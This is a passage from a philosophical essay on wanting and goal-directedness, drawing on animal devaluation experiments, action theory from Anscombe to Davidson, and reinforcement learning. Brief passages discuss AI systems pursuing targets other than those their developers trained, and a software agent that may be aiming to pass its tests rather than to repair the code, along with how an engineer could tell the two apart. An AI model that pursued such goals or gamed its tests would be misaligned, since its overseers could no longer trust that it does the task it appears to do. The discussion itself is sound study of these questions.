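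This is a considerable improvement, and it describes fairly well how people find out what animals want. But it still has a gap as a definition, which Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both pointed out in 1957. What someone does depends on what he believes as well as on what he wants. A thirsty man who thinks the tap water is poisoned leaves it alone, and so does a man who isn't thirsty. The observer can tell the first man that the water is safe and see whether he drinks. But if he still refuses, she can't know whether he isn't thirsty or doesn't believe her. She has to assume something about his beliefs to learn about his wants, and something about his wants to learn about his beliefs. So no pattern of movement goes with wanting water by itself.

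This objection doesn't apply to the thermostat, because we don't need to credit it with beliefs. The revised account may therefore cover goals in the thin sense in which a thermostat has one, but leave out part of what we mean when we say a person wants something.

### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Some writers on AI accept the thin sense because they care mainly about what a system will do. Nate Soares has used "wanting" in what he calls the behaviorist sense, for a system that persists in turning back towards some target whatever obstacles it meets. In 2023, he argued that AI systems' weakness at long tasks and their lack of want-like behaviour were more or less the same fact. Long tasks go wrong in ways that nobody can plan for, so a system that finishes them must be good at getting back on course. He added that the target need not be the one the system's developers trained it to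 reach.

The claim that succeeding at long tasks takes persistence is close to true by definition. The stronger claim, that the system will also persist outside the task, doesn't follow from it. Stockfish, for example, keeps finding strong moves throughout a chess game but does nothing to stop someone tipping over the board. Critics have said that arguments about AI risk move from the first claim to the second without justification.

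Whether a system wants something also depends on where we draw its boundary. A language model might give equally good advice on how to get X or Y when asked. On its own, it doesn't persist in pursuing either. But if we put it in a loop that keeps asking how to get X and carries out the answers, the combined system does persist in pursuing X. By Soares's definition, that system wants X, and it would want Y instead if someone changed the question to ask about Y.

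Scheffler's second difficulty applies here too. If an agent is repairing faulty software and someone deletes a file that it needs, it may well write the file again and carry on. This doesn't show whether the agent is trying to repair the software or to get it through its tests, because both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the tests are sound. To find out which goal the agent has, an engineer would have to include a test that rejects the correct repair.

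*The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arranges "wantlike" behaviour on a scale. A rock rolling downhill is at the bottom, with none, unlike an object that would keep changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines. A thermostat shows a little, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater for ever without detecting the fault.

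The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to the mouth of her burrow and go inside to inspect it. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches away. She came out, dragged the cricket back and went in to inspect the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. If Anyone Builds It treats the second wasp as more purposeful, because she seemed to learn that her method was failing. It also speculates that a beaver may be more purposeful still. If the first twigs a beaver picks up are rotten, it can perhaps learn to expect the same of twigs that look like them.

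The wasps show that ranking systems by persistence alone puts them in the wrong order. The first wasp was persistent in getting the cricket to the entrance, returning it there forty times in a row, but she had no other way of getting it inside. So the scale measures how many kinds of obstacle a system can overcome and whether it can find new methods. Whether this can be quantified is a separate question.

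Even so, *If Anyone Builds It* describes the upper part of the scale by what goes on inside, such as predicting the results of actions and searching for those that lead to a preferred result. It concedes that the clever wasps might have been following slightly more complicated fixed rules. If two wasps behave identically in every test, one because she predicts what will happen and the other because she follows such rules, a purely behavioural account has to put them at the same point on the scale.

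### Fields

McShea and Babcock keep persistence and plasticity as the marks of a goal. In what they call field theory, both are possible because a goal-directed thing always sits inside something larger that guides it. The sound of a ship fills the water around a homing torpedo, so the torpedo can find the ship again wherever a current carries it. A dung beetle rolls its ball away from the pile in a straight line by keeping track of the Milky Way. A watch that receives a signal from a telephone corrects itself when it runs slow, which an old mechanical watch can't do.

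By this standard, the marble has a goal after all, since gravity guides it to the bottom of the bowl. A hurricane, which rebuilds itself over warm water, has one too. McShea and Babcock accept both as goal-directed, but only to a degree, which they measure by how many layers of guidance are nested within a system and how many run side by side. The marble has a single layer, while the beetle has several, along with separate systems for avoiding obstacles, finding mates and regulating its body.

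They suggest that a human want is also a field, probably some broad pattern of brain activity that surrounds the mechanisms for thought and movement. If someone on his way to post a letter stops to chat with a neighbour, the want remains in the background and prompts him to continue afterwards. They acknowledge that this is speculative and has no positive evidence yet. But if they are right, neuroscientists should find the mechanisms for thought and movement physically embedded in something larger that steers them.

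Treating goals as a matter of degree makes the marble less of a problem. But we can know which field guides a thing without knowing its goal. The beetle, for example, steers by the Milky Way but isn't trying to get there. And if a field gives the cat at the empty mousehole its goal, that field must be inside the cat, so we are no longer talking about a pattern that anyone can observe.

McShea's earlier paper, *Machine wanting* (2013), argues that no machine that runs on pure logic will ever want anything, because wants are physical things or events and a chain of pure logic can only end in a proposition. McShea allows that a standard computer might simulate the required arrangement, in which a larger process guides a smaller one running inside it, but suspects that physical containment works better and that wanting machines may need a new kind of hardware.

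The first part of this argument is not enough to prove its conclusion. A running computer is a physical process, not just a series of propositions, so it can switch on a kettle even though a chain of logic cannot. A homing torpedo steered by a digital chip is still surrounded by the sound of the ship, so it is goal-directed by field theory's own standard.

The allowance for simulated fields is more interesting for a language-model agent. Its instructions usually stay in the text that the network reads before each step, and they can bring the agent back to its task after a distraction, much as the want to post a letter does for the man. An engineer could check how far the comparison holds by deleting the instructions halfway through a job. If the agent then abandoned the task, the instructions had been guiding it. If it carried on, she would have to find out whether it was working from its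 own earlier notes or from something in its weights.

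## Is wanting a state that can be found inside the agent?

Two wasps that behave identically in every test may still work differently inside. Many philosophers and psychologists think of a want as a state of the agent that helps cause what it does, much as an infection causes a fever. On this view, a man can still want a drink while he talks on the telephone, because the state is still there even though something else keeps him from acting on it. His behaviour is then only evidence of the want, and an experimenter can look for better evidence.

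The view needs a way to tell wants from other inner states that cause behaviour, especially beliefs. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man buys margarine. The man's mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing his list, whereas the detective's mistake is in the list he wrote.

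Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Someone who finds that a belief doesn't match the world ought to change the belief, whereas a desire moves its owner to make the world match it. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) similarly describes a goal as something that a system compares with the world and that prompts it to look for an action when the two differ.

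### Doing without "should"

The word "should" is awkward for anyone who hopes to find wants by experiment, since no instrument can detect that a state should match something. Michael Smith's "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987) replaces "should" with dispositions. On his account, a belief that p tends to go away when the person perceives that p is false, while a desire that p tends to last despite that perception and disposes her to bring p about.

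Smith's account works well for the man at the dry tap. His belief that there is water disappears at once, while his desire for a drink survives and he goes looking for a bottle. But the account also seems to work for the thermostat. The curve of its metal strip changes with the temperature, as a belief would, while the dial setting stays the same and keeps the furnace burning until the room is warm. Smith could answer that a thermostat doesn't perceive anything, but Lloyd Humberstone argued in 1992 that a perception is itself supposed to match the world. If so, Smith's explanation of direction of fit is circular.

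Some human desires are counterexamples too. David Sobel and David Copp (2001) describe fair-weather fans, who want their team to win until they see it losing. Their desire goes away when they perceive that the team isn't winning, just as Smith says a belief would. Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagined creatures rooted to the ground that care a great deal about the weather but can't do anything. They want the sun to come out but have no disposition to make it come out.

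Smith can reply that he described only tendencies, and that a fickle fan is an exception. The rooted creatures are harder for him to explain, because none of them has ever had the disposition. His account seems to describe what most desires do and is a good guide to where an experimenter should look, but it probably isn't a definition of desire.

### Making a rat go off sugar

Psychologists have found a way to test for beliefs and desires in animals that can't talk. In a 1990 paper, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two conditions that an animal's action must meet to be goal-directed in the sense that calls for an explanation by beliefs and desires. The action must depend on a belief that it brings about some outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. An experimenter can test for the belief by changing what the action leads to, and for the desire by changing how much the outcome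 is worth to the animal.

Wayne Hershberger's chicks did badly on the first check. He made their food bowl retreat when they walked towards it and come nearer when they walked away. They kept walking towards it and got the food only about 30 per cent of the time. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that this might be often enough for a chick to go on believing that approaching works. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, described a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food. They then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked at the signal. It pecked, got nothing and eventually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, which set the bird pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A bird that pecked because it believed pecking brought food would have no reason to start again just after getting food without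 pecking.

The test for desire is called outcome devaluation. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, one group then ate the pellets before being injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets. The experimenters then let both groups press the lever again without delivering any pellets, and the first group pressed less than the second.

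It matters that no pellets arrived during the test, because otherwise a rat could have pressed, tasted something nasty and stopped, without ever having pressed in order to get a pellet. The rat had learned separately that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad, and it had to combine the two. If training had only created a habit of pressing whenever the lever was there, illness at another time would not have changed how much the rat pressed.

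The design also avoids a difficulty that Bennett (1991) raises for animals in *How to read minds in behavior*, which is that behaviour reveals wants and beliefs only in combination. The experimenters don't need to know exactly what the rats believe about the lever, because both groups had the same training and so should have about the same beliefs. The groups differ in what has happened to the value of the pellets, so a difference in pressing is good evidence that the value matters.

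In a later experiment, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in sequence, with half the rats learning the opposite order. In a single session with sugar solution as the reward, eight rats performed the first action 5.8 times a minute and the second 6.9 times, while the other eight averaged 5.5 and 6.5. The first eight were injected with lithium chloride straight afterwards, and the other eight six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the two groups did not differ reliably on the first.

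In a second experiment, Balleine and colleagues injected all the rats immediately and then let half of them taste the sugar again before the test. The rats that tasted it again cut down on the first action as well. It seems that a rat has to find out by tasting that it no longer likes a food before the change affects actions several steps away from the food. Robert Rescorla had found that rats pressed less even without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suggest that his rats, which didn't have to push open a panel to reach the food, were closer to the reward when they pressed.

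A negative result in a test for desire is hard to interpret. Heyes and Dickinson warn that switching rats from hunger to thirst changes how they work for sugar solution only if they have already tried it while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for it. Heyes and Dickinson still insist on a test that an animal can fail, because without one people will end up ascribing wants even to sunflowers that turn to the light.

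### Why some rats keep pressing

Overtrained rats often fail the devaluation test. Adams reported in 1982 that, after the pellets had made them ill, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less than controls, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as controls, even though they would no longer eat the pellets.

Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues define a habit as a learned action that is insensitive to the current value of its outcome. People have such habits. Castelfranchi's example is stopping at a red light, which a learner has to decide to do and an experienced driver does automatically, at least until she hears an ambulance behind her.

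Something other than the amount of practice may produce the habit. Dickinson suggested in 1985 that a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences what happens when it presses less, and so loses track of the connection between pressing and food. This should depend on how the rat gets its food. If a pellet comes after a certain number of presses, pressing faster always brings food sooner. If a pellet becomes available only after a certain time, most extra presses bring nothing. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that rats rewarded for the number of presses remained sensitive to the pellets' value, and even appeared to become more sensitive with training.

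Devaluation therefore separates two rats that someone watching them press the lever would have grouped together. Each presses hundreds of times, and the overtrained rat may well be more persistent, but only the other rat stops when the food is no longer worth having. If wanting the food means that its value is part of what makes the rat press, then the overtrained rat doesn't want it, though it may have wanted it before pressing became a habit.

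### Wanting without liking

Wanting something may not be just expecting to enjoy it, even though both experiments changed how much the rats enjoyed a food. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that the brain produces wanting and enjoyment separately. In a 1998 study, they gave rats a toxin that destroyed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger between nerve cells, in parts of the brain involved in motivation. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But they still licked their lips, as normal rats do, when the experimenters squirted sugar solution into their mouths, and they gaped at a bitter taste. They apparently still liked sugar but no longer did anything to get it.

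Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks to mean something narrower than the ordinary word, the pull that a reward, or a cue for one, exerts on an animal. This pull can operate without any belief about what an action will bring about. They think drugs can strengthen it, so that an addict is drawn to a drug that he no longer enjoys and, in the ordinary sense, does not want to take.

The chain experiment may show a similar division. Balleine and colleagues attribute the quick drop in the action nearest the sugar to a pull of this sort, and the slower drop in the earlier action to what the rat had learned about the sugar's value. If they are right, at least two states in a rat's head could be called wanting sugar, and for a while after the illness one has weakened more than the other. An investigator looking for a single state of wanting would have to decide which one she meant.

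### Is desire like water?

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that desire is a natural kind, a category whose members share a hidden nature that explains their familiar features. People could recognise water long before they knew that it was H₂O. In the same way, he says, we recognise desires because they move us to act and because we are pleased when they are fulfilled, but they are desires because of a third feature, their connection with the brain's system for learning from reward.

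Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys in the 1990s show how that system works. Some dopamine cells fired when a monkey unexpectedly got juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light instead. If the juice then didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Their firing seemed to track whether things were going better or worse than predicted, and the brain could use such a signal to strengthen whatever had led up to it. On Schroeder's theory, to want something for its own sake is to have a brain in which representing that outcome counts towards this signal as a reward.

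On this theory, Strawson's rooted creatures could want sunshine if seeing the sun come out drove learning of this kind in them. The theory also makes desire an empirical category, because it could turn out to be false. Berridge and Robinson's rats are a problem for it, because they could still learn that a taste was bad with almost no dopamine left. This suggests that dopamine does more for motivation than for learning. The John Templeton Foundation is also less confident than Schroeder about how much we know. It wrote in a research call that researchers know a great deal about what biases our wants but very little about what wants are, and that they don't know the neurological bases of wants.

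An obvious objection is that a creature without dopamine might want things too. In honeybees, a different chemical, octopamine, appears to do at least part of the same job, and it would be odd to conclude from this that a bee can't want nectar. Schroeder can answer that wanting depends on the kind of learning the system does. This is a good reply, but if the chemistry doesn't matter, an engineer can build the same kind of learning into a computer, and Schroeder then has to say whether that computer has desires.

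Another objection is that examining a brain state doesn't reveal what would satisfy the want. A neuroscientist might find the cells that are active when a man wants a drink, but she couldn't tell from their activity whether the want is for water, a wet mouth, or simply no longer being thirsty.

One reply is that a researcher can vary the outcomes. Rescorla's rats had earned pellets with one action and sugar solution with another. When one of these foods was followed by illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned it, so they were seeking a particular food and not just something to eat. Further experiments could test whether the taste or the calories matter. The philosopher Fred Dretske's more general reply is that an inner state represents something in the world if it is correlated with that thing and came to control behaviour because of the correlation. A bird that has learned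 to peck at red pellets has a state that represents red pellets, even though the state itself is not red.

These replies mostly succeed. Experiments can identify the outcome a state responds to more and more precisely, with no apparent limit. But a neuroscientist who calls the state unfulfilled when that outcome doesn't occur has to treat the outcome as what the state is for. Dretske's account derives this purpose from the function the state acquired through learning. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) makes a related point about a person who crosses a road because she wants to be on the other side. The explanation cites an earlier state, as a causal explanation would, but we judge it by asking whether the want justifies crossing. This is one reason philosophers dispute whether reasons are causes.

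### Machines that learn from reward

Engineers have built systems that learn in the way Schultz's recordings suggest. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks whether this kind of learning gives a system goals, and compares two programs. AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by guessing a label, receiving the correct one and adjusting its weights. DQN learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen and changes in the score, without being told which moves were correct.

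Both programs satisfy Dretske's conditions, since each learned to respond selectively to what its inner states indicate. Butlin thinks that only DQN is an agent. AlexNet's answer has no effect on which image comes next, while DQN's moves change what it faces later, and it learns to make moves because of the rewards they lead to. It does this by correcting its estimates with an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

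Here Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total reward after taking action a in situation s, R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

Suppose a simulated rat learns this way, with γ at 0.9 and all its estimates starting at zero. For simplicity, assume each correction removes the whole error. Pressing a lever brings a pellet, and eating the pellet gives a reward of 10, so the estimate for eating rises to 10. The next time the rat presses, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for pressing rises to 9. Pulling a chain brings a drink worth 6, so the estimate for pulling settles at 5.4.

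If we then remove the lever and chain and let the rat eat pellets that give a reward of −5, the estimate for eating falls to −5. The estimate for pressing is still 9, because the rule corrects only the action just taken. When the lever and chain return, the rat presses the lever for a pellet it would refuse to eat, as an overtrained animal does.

Other systems would pass the test, including R-Max, another program that Butlin discusses. It keeps one table of where each action leads and another of how rewarding each situation is, and uses them to look ahead before choosing. If the second table records that pellets are now bad, R-Max will pull the chain without further practice. The two tables look much like the belief and the desire that Heyes and Dickinson required.

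Butlin counts both kinds of system as having goals, and says he isn't describing goal-directed behaviour as opposed to habit. So DQN can have a goal in his sense while lacking anything that would qualify as a desire under the devaluation test.

His account also implies that even a complete description of a system's present state might not show whether it has goals, because whether it is an agent depends on how it came to be as it is. An engineer could train a second network to copy DQN's moves by giving it the correct move for every situation. Butlin says that the copy is not an agent, even if it behaves identically, because its own learning took no account of where its moves led. He also says that DQN remains an agent after its engineers stop it learning.

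Only some language models are agents on Butlin's account. A model that has only learned to predict the next word is not, since its guesses in training never affected what it read next. Reinforcement learning can change this, but whether it does depends on what we count as one output. If each word is an output, a model rewarded for whole answers has learned to choose words partly for what they lead to. If the whole answer is one output, its training is more like learning which of several slot machines pays best, which Butlin thinks is not generally enough for agency. For an agent that issues commands, reads the results and earns a reward only when the software finally works, how we count outputs hardly matters, because its outputs change its later inputs either way.

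None of this shows that such an agent wants reward. In his talk slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin points out that in a simple case the reward arrives after the network has produced its output and only adjusts the weights, so it doesn't affect how the network processed that input. He contrasts this with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that evaluates possible future positions and makes moves leading to good ones more likely. That part still works when there is no reward or learning, so it is a better candidate for a desire than the reward signal.

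Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose that one criterion of agency in AI systems is action grounded in beliefs and desires. A devaluation test would be one way to apply this criterion to the software agent. Suppose the agent has learned that running a certain program produces a report, and an engineer tells it, without further training, that nobody needs the report any more. If the agent keeps running the program, it may have only a habit. If it stops, the report's value was probably helping to guide its behavior, but perhaps only because producing the report was a way of doing what the user asked. To find out whether the agent wanted to please the user, the engineer would have to devalue pleasing the user too, and it is much less clear how she could do that.

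## Why do some philosophers hold that purposes cannot be reduced to causes?

An experimenter who makes a rat ill to see whether it stops pressing a lever assumes that wants help cause behaviour. If that is right, "she went to the kitchen because she wanted a drink" reports a cause, just as "the road was slippery because it had rained" does. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons for acting could not cause anything.

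These philosophers accept that muscles and nerves have causes, but they argue that a list of earlier events cannot tell us what someone was doing or what would count as success. If we learn that a woman walking to the kitchen wanted a drink, we learn both.

The claim that purposes cannot be reduced to causes could be about meaning or about facts. On the first reading, no statement about causes means the same as "she did it to get a drink". On the second, the world contains facts about purposes in addition to all the facts about causes. Someone can accept the first without accepting the second. For example, nobody could define checkmate in the language of physics, because people play chess with wooden pieces, on screens and by post. But a checkmate on a wooden board needs nothing beyond the board, the pieces and two players who follow the rules.

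### Trying to get

Anscombe (1957) wrote in *Intention* that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get, which she thought took more than moving towards a thing. When a dog smells meat behind a door and scratches at it, we say the dog is trying to get the meat because it can know, or at least think, that the meat is there. A marble rolling towards the bottom of a bowl isn't trying to get there, because it doesn't think anything. So anyone who describes a movement as trying has already described it as being for something.

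We can also ask people what they want a thing for. Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked why, answers that he doesn't want it for anything and just wants it. Most of us would not understand him. If he said that the smell reminded him of the river where he grew up, we would. Anscombe concludes that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". *On Desiring the Desirable* explains that the man may be wrong to think the mud has the good feature, but the feature must really be a form of good.

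Anscombe's claim that wanting something requires seeing some good in it may be too strong. Donald Davidson, who became the leading defender of the view that reasons are causes, describes a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be worth doing, even when he gives in. Anscombe could reply that something about the paint must still attract him. But if having a yen for something always counts as seeing some good in it, it is hard to think of a want that would refute her claim.

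Her distinction between reasons and mental causes is more convincing. Suppose a man knocks a cup off a table and explains that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He has given a mental cause of the movement, but not a reason for knocking the cup over. If he had said he wanted to hear it smash, he would have given a reason. Anyone who treats wants as causes therefore has to explain how they differ from mental causes like thinking one saw a face.

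### Melden's argument

A. I. Melden thought that no such theory could succeed. In *Free Action* (1961), he relied on David Hume's principle that a cause and its effect are distinct, with no logical connection between them. We can describe a spark without mentioning an explosion, and we learn only from experience that one may lead to the other. But we can't describe a want for a drink without mentioning a drink. We can describe a tickle in the throat without mentioning a drink, but a tickle isn't a want for anything. Melden concluded that a want cannot be an inner event that causes someone to get what she wants. *Functional Explanations* calls this sort of argument strikingly simple, since Hume's principle is the only premise it adds to the claim that reasons and actions are conceptually connected.

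The argument would also rule out ordinary cases of cause and effect. Nobody can identify something as an order for coal without mentioning coal, yet such orders regularly cause coal to arrive. A clerk could also describe the same order without mentioning coal, as the blue slip in the tray. The logical connection is between two descriptions, and it doesn't prevent the things described from being cause and effect.

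Davidson made the point more formally in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). If A caused B, we can call A "the cause of B". The sentence "the cause of B caused B" is then true by logic alone, but A still caused B. He adds that the link between a want and an action is looser than the one between being soluble and dissolving. A want also shows in feelings and in actions other than the one it explains.

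Melden had another argument, which this reply doesn't refute. Suppose a driver raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden says a cause inside the driver could explain at most why his arm went up, not why he raised it. If we define raising one's arm as the arm going up together with a desire to raise one's arm, the definition is circular, because it contains the term it is meant to define. This circularity doesn't show that the desire had no effect, but it makes it hard to see how we could define action by adding causes to mere movements.

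### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson holds that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a want, and believes that her action will serve it. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it doesn't give him a reason for alerting the prowler.

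Davidson agreed with his opponents that a reason explains an action only under certain descriptions, and that giving a reason redescribes the action. But he argued that this doesn't stop the reason from being a cause, because we often redescribe events by mentioning their causes. When we say that an injured man was burned, for example, we redescribe his injury by naming its cause.

Davidson's main argument concerns the word "because". Suppose a man poisons Charles, who is in pain. The man wants to spare Charles the pain, and he also wants him out of the way. Either want would make sense of the poisoning, but the man may have acted on only one of them, and he may even be wrong about which. Davidson holds that the want he acted on is the one that caused the action. Davidson challenged anyone who disagreed to say what else could turn "he wanted Charles out of the way and he poisoned him" into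 "he poisoned him because he wanted him out of the way".

A common objection to treating wants as causes was that causes require laws, and no law links a given want to what a person will do. Davidson replied that the laws need not mention wants. He compared wants to the weather. We care whether an afternoon will be cool and rainy, but the exact laws that govern the weather don't use those terms. Similarly, a want may cause an action under some law of physics or neurology, although no exact law mentions wants. Davidson thus thought that wants are causes, but that talk of wants could not be translated into physics.

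In 1973, Davidson himself raised a difficulty for his theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and realises that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens and the other man falls. *On deviant causal chains* explains that the climber's want and belief cause the loosening and would also make sense of it, which is all that Davidson's early theory seemed to require, yet he did not let go on purpose. In Bill Brewer's retelling, the climber's reasons cause her to let go, but they are not why she does it.

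One answer to the case of the nervous climber is that a want has to guide a movement as well as start it. Suppose the rope runs through a clamp that opens only when someone squeezes it. A climber who means to drop his partner will squeeze the clamp, but the nervous climber's hand will still go slack, which now keeps his partner safe. An experimenter could in principle test for this difference, much as she tests whether a rat's lever pressing depends on the value of the food.

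This is a good reply, but it may not give us a definition, because we would still have to say which kinds of guidance count. Davidson came to think that we cannot analyse the freedom to act without using the notion of intention, and he admitted that this contradicted a footnote in his 1963 paper that had looked forward to such an analysis. The climber example therefore shows that being caused by a want is not enough to make a movement purposive, but it gives no reason to think that a want could make a movement purposive without causing it.

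### Sehon and the Martians

Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, offers an answer to Davidson's challenge that does not appeal to causes. He holds that we explain behaviour by citing the state of affairs the agent was directing it towards, and that no causal explanation means the same. Frederick Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, sets out the two principles Sehon uses to identify this state of affairs. Given their beliefs and circumstances, agents act in ways that suit their goals, and they have goals that are of value.

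Sehon would work out why the man poisoned Charles by asking what the man would have done in other circumstances. If he would still have poured the poison after a doctor had cured Charles's pain, he probably wasn't doing it to spare him pain. Sehon doesn't apply his principles to missiles or to plants that turn towards the sun, because causes explain everything they do. He also leaves out wasps, but he includes cats, since it makes sense to say that being let outside is good from a cat's point of view.

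Davidson could ask what makes these claims about what someone would have done in other circumstances true. A review of Sehon's *Free Will and Action Explanation* illustrates the difficulty with Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. If he would have turned it up even with his wife out, that suggests his purpose was to scare the cat. But perhaps that would have been his purpose only if she had been out, and because she was home, he did it to annoy her. Sehon says that facts about Joe's purposes make the claims true and that nothing more basic makes those facts true. The reviewer replies that the claims depend on the reasons Joe had, which brings back the question of how a reason comes to be the one he acts on.

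Alfred Mele criticises Sehon's account with a thought experiment. Norm intends to climb a ladder and fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse his body and send electrical jolts to his muscles, so that his body moves up the ladder just as it would have done without them. If he shows any sign of changing his mind, they give him back control. These movements suit Norm's goal perfectly, so on Sehon's account he is climbing to get his hat. Mele argues that Norm isn't climbing at all, because the Martians are moving him.

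Sehon replies that Norm is acting. He argues that if Norm had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had moved his finger, we would hold him fully responsible. He also compares Norm to Jane, whose finger is paralysed. Doctors have put a device in her brain that detects when she is about to move the finger, and a computer then sends the right signals to move it. Sehon thinks that Jane surely moves her finger. The reviewer doubts that she does, and adds that we would not blame Norm for the shot unless we already thought he had fired it.

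The reviewer also proposed a case in which the Martians start moving Norm's body before he has any wish to climb. Sehon agrees that Norm isn't acting in that case, because he would be baffled to find himself on a ladder. But the reviewer points out that bafflement is a poor test, since a man deep in thought may be surprised to find that he has followed the smell of fresh cookies to the kitchen.

Jane's device seems more like a replacement nerve than the Martians do, because it has no plans of its own, whereas the Martians could decide to stop helping Norm. But we judge both cases by how the intention and the movement are connected. Mele therefore seems right that acting for a purpose involves some causal condition, even if nobody has managed to state it without a word like "guide".

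Sehon also leaves it as a brute fact that explaining people by their goals works so well. Sara Worley, reviewing his *Teleological Realism*, objects that we wouldn't say this about a chess computer. Even if no statement about circuits means the same as "it moved a pawn in order to control the centre", someone who knows how the program works can explain why it is useful to describe the machine this way. Worley sees no reason we couldn't do the same for human beings. Similarly, even if an engineer can't translate "the agent rewrote the file in order to repair the software" into arithmetic, she can try to find out what about the network makes that description apt.

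### Charles Taylor's laws

Charles Taylor, a different philosopher from the Richard Taylor who wrote about the towed torpedo, held that explanations by purpose are irreducible and that we can test them. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he argued that they depend on a special form of law. Let B be some behaviour and G a goal:

B occurs because the state of the system and its surroundings is such that B is required for G.

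A hungry predator stalks its prey because stalking will get it a meal. Bennett restates the idea as a law that whenever an action A would bring an animal a goal G, the animal does A.

Such a law has content that we can test. If we knew that a rat was "seeking food" only because it had turned left, we could not use this to explain the turn. But we can find out which path leads to the food before the rat moves. If we then block that path and open another, we can use the law to predict where the rat should go. Fabre's wasp fails this test, since she kept going into her burrow alone when she only needed to take the cricket with her.

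A teleological law also treats one outcome as special. If an animal's behaviour is for the sake of G, we should expect it to reach G, and we look for interference when it doesn't. Newton's law of inertia, by contrast, doesn't favour any direction, so a body moving north needs no more explanation than one moving south. Nor is rain a special outcome for a cloud, so dry air that evaporates the drops hasn't interfered with anything.

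A thermostat obeys a law of Taylor's form, since the furnace comes on whenever the room needs it to stay warm. But we can derive this law from ordinary facts about the metal strip, the switch and the furnace. Taylor therefore added that a truly teleological law must be basic, meaning that it cannot be explained by laws that don't mention purposes. He argued that behaviourist psychologists had failed to explain human and animal behaviour without mentioning purposes, but he thought the evidence did not yet settle the matter.

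The physiologist Denis Noble objected in 1967. Suppose an experimenter hides food behind one of three doors and a hungry rat always goes to the right one. Each time, the rat's brain must be in some state that leads to the movement. Call the brain states E1, E2 and E3 and the movements B1, B2 and B3. We can then write down three laws that don't mention food or goals:

E1 → B1, E2 → B2, E3 → B3

These laws fit the rat's behaviour exactly as well as the law that it goes wherever the food is. It seems that we could always produce a list like this. Noble recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* (2022) that Taylor's view seemed to require differences in behaviour with no corresponding differences in the body, which he found hard to accept as a physiologist.

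Taylor answered that he didn't need a gap. Every movement might have its brain state, yet the brain states together might show no order that explained the behaviour. Only someone who looked at the behaviour and the goal would see a pattern. If the experimenter added a fourth door and put the food behind it, we could predict where the rat should go from the law about food, but not from the list of three. Noble found this reply very interesting, but countered that the question had now become conceptual and no experiment could settle it.

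He was partly right. Suppose a neuroscientist concludes that the rat turns towards the stronger smell. She could test this by putting strong-smelling food behind glass on the left and weaker-smelling food within reach on the right. Going left would refute the law about getting food, and going right would refute her own. So experiments can refute a particular teleological or mechanical law. But when both laws fit every case, no experiment can settle whether the pattern in the behaviour counts as the explanation.

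The change in Taylor's position affects whether a language-model agent counts as having purposes. An engineer can calculate everything the network does from its weights and input, without mentioning a goal. Under Taylor's 1964 standard, any law about the agent's goals therefore fails to be basic, just as the thermostat's does. Under his 1967 standard, the agent may well have purposes, because the billions of numbers in that calculation may show no order that anyone could use to explain why it rewrote a file. But it might then lose those purposes if researchers came to understand the numbers better, even though nothing in the agent had changed. This suggests that Taylor's reply is about what counts as a good explanation, not about what the agent contains.

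Taylor's law needs a further change to cover human beings, who act on beliefs that may be mistaken. A man goes to the tap he thinks is working, even if it isn't. The law should therefore mention what he believes the goal requires, but as we have seen, it is hard to test for wants and beliefs separately. Even so, Taylor's work is good evidence that a description can be purposive and still turn out to be wrong.

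### Do powers give a cloud a goal?

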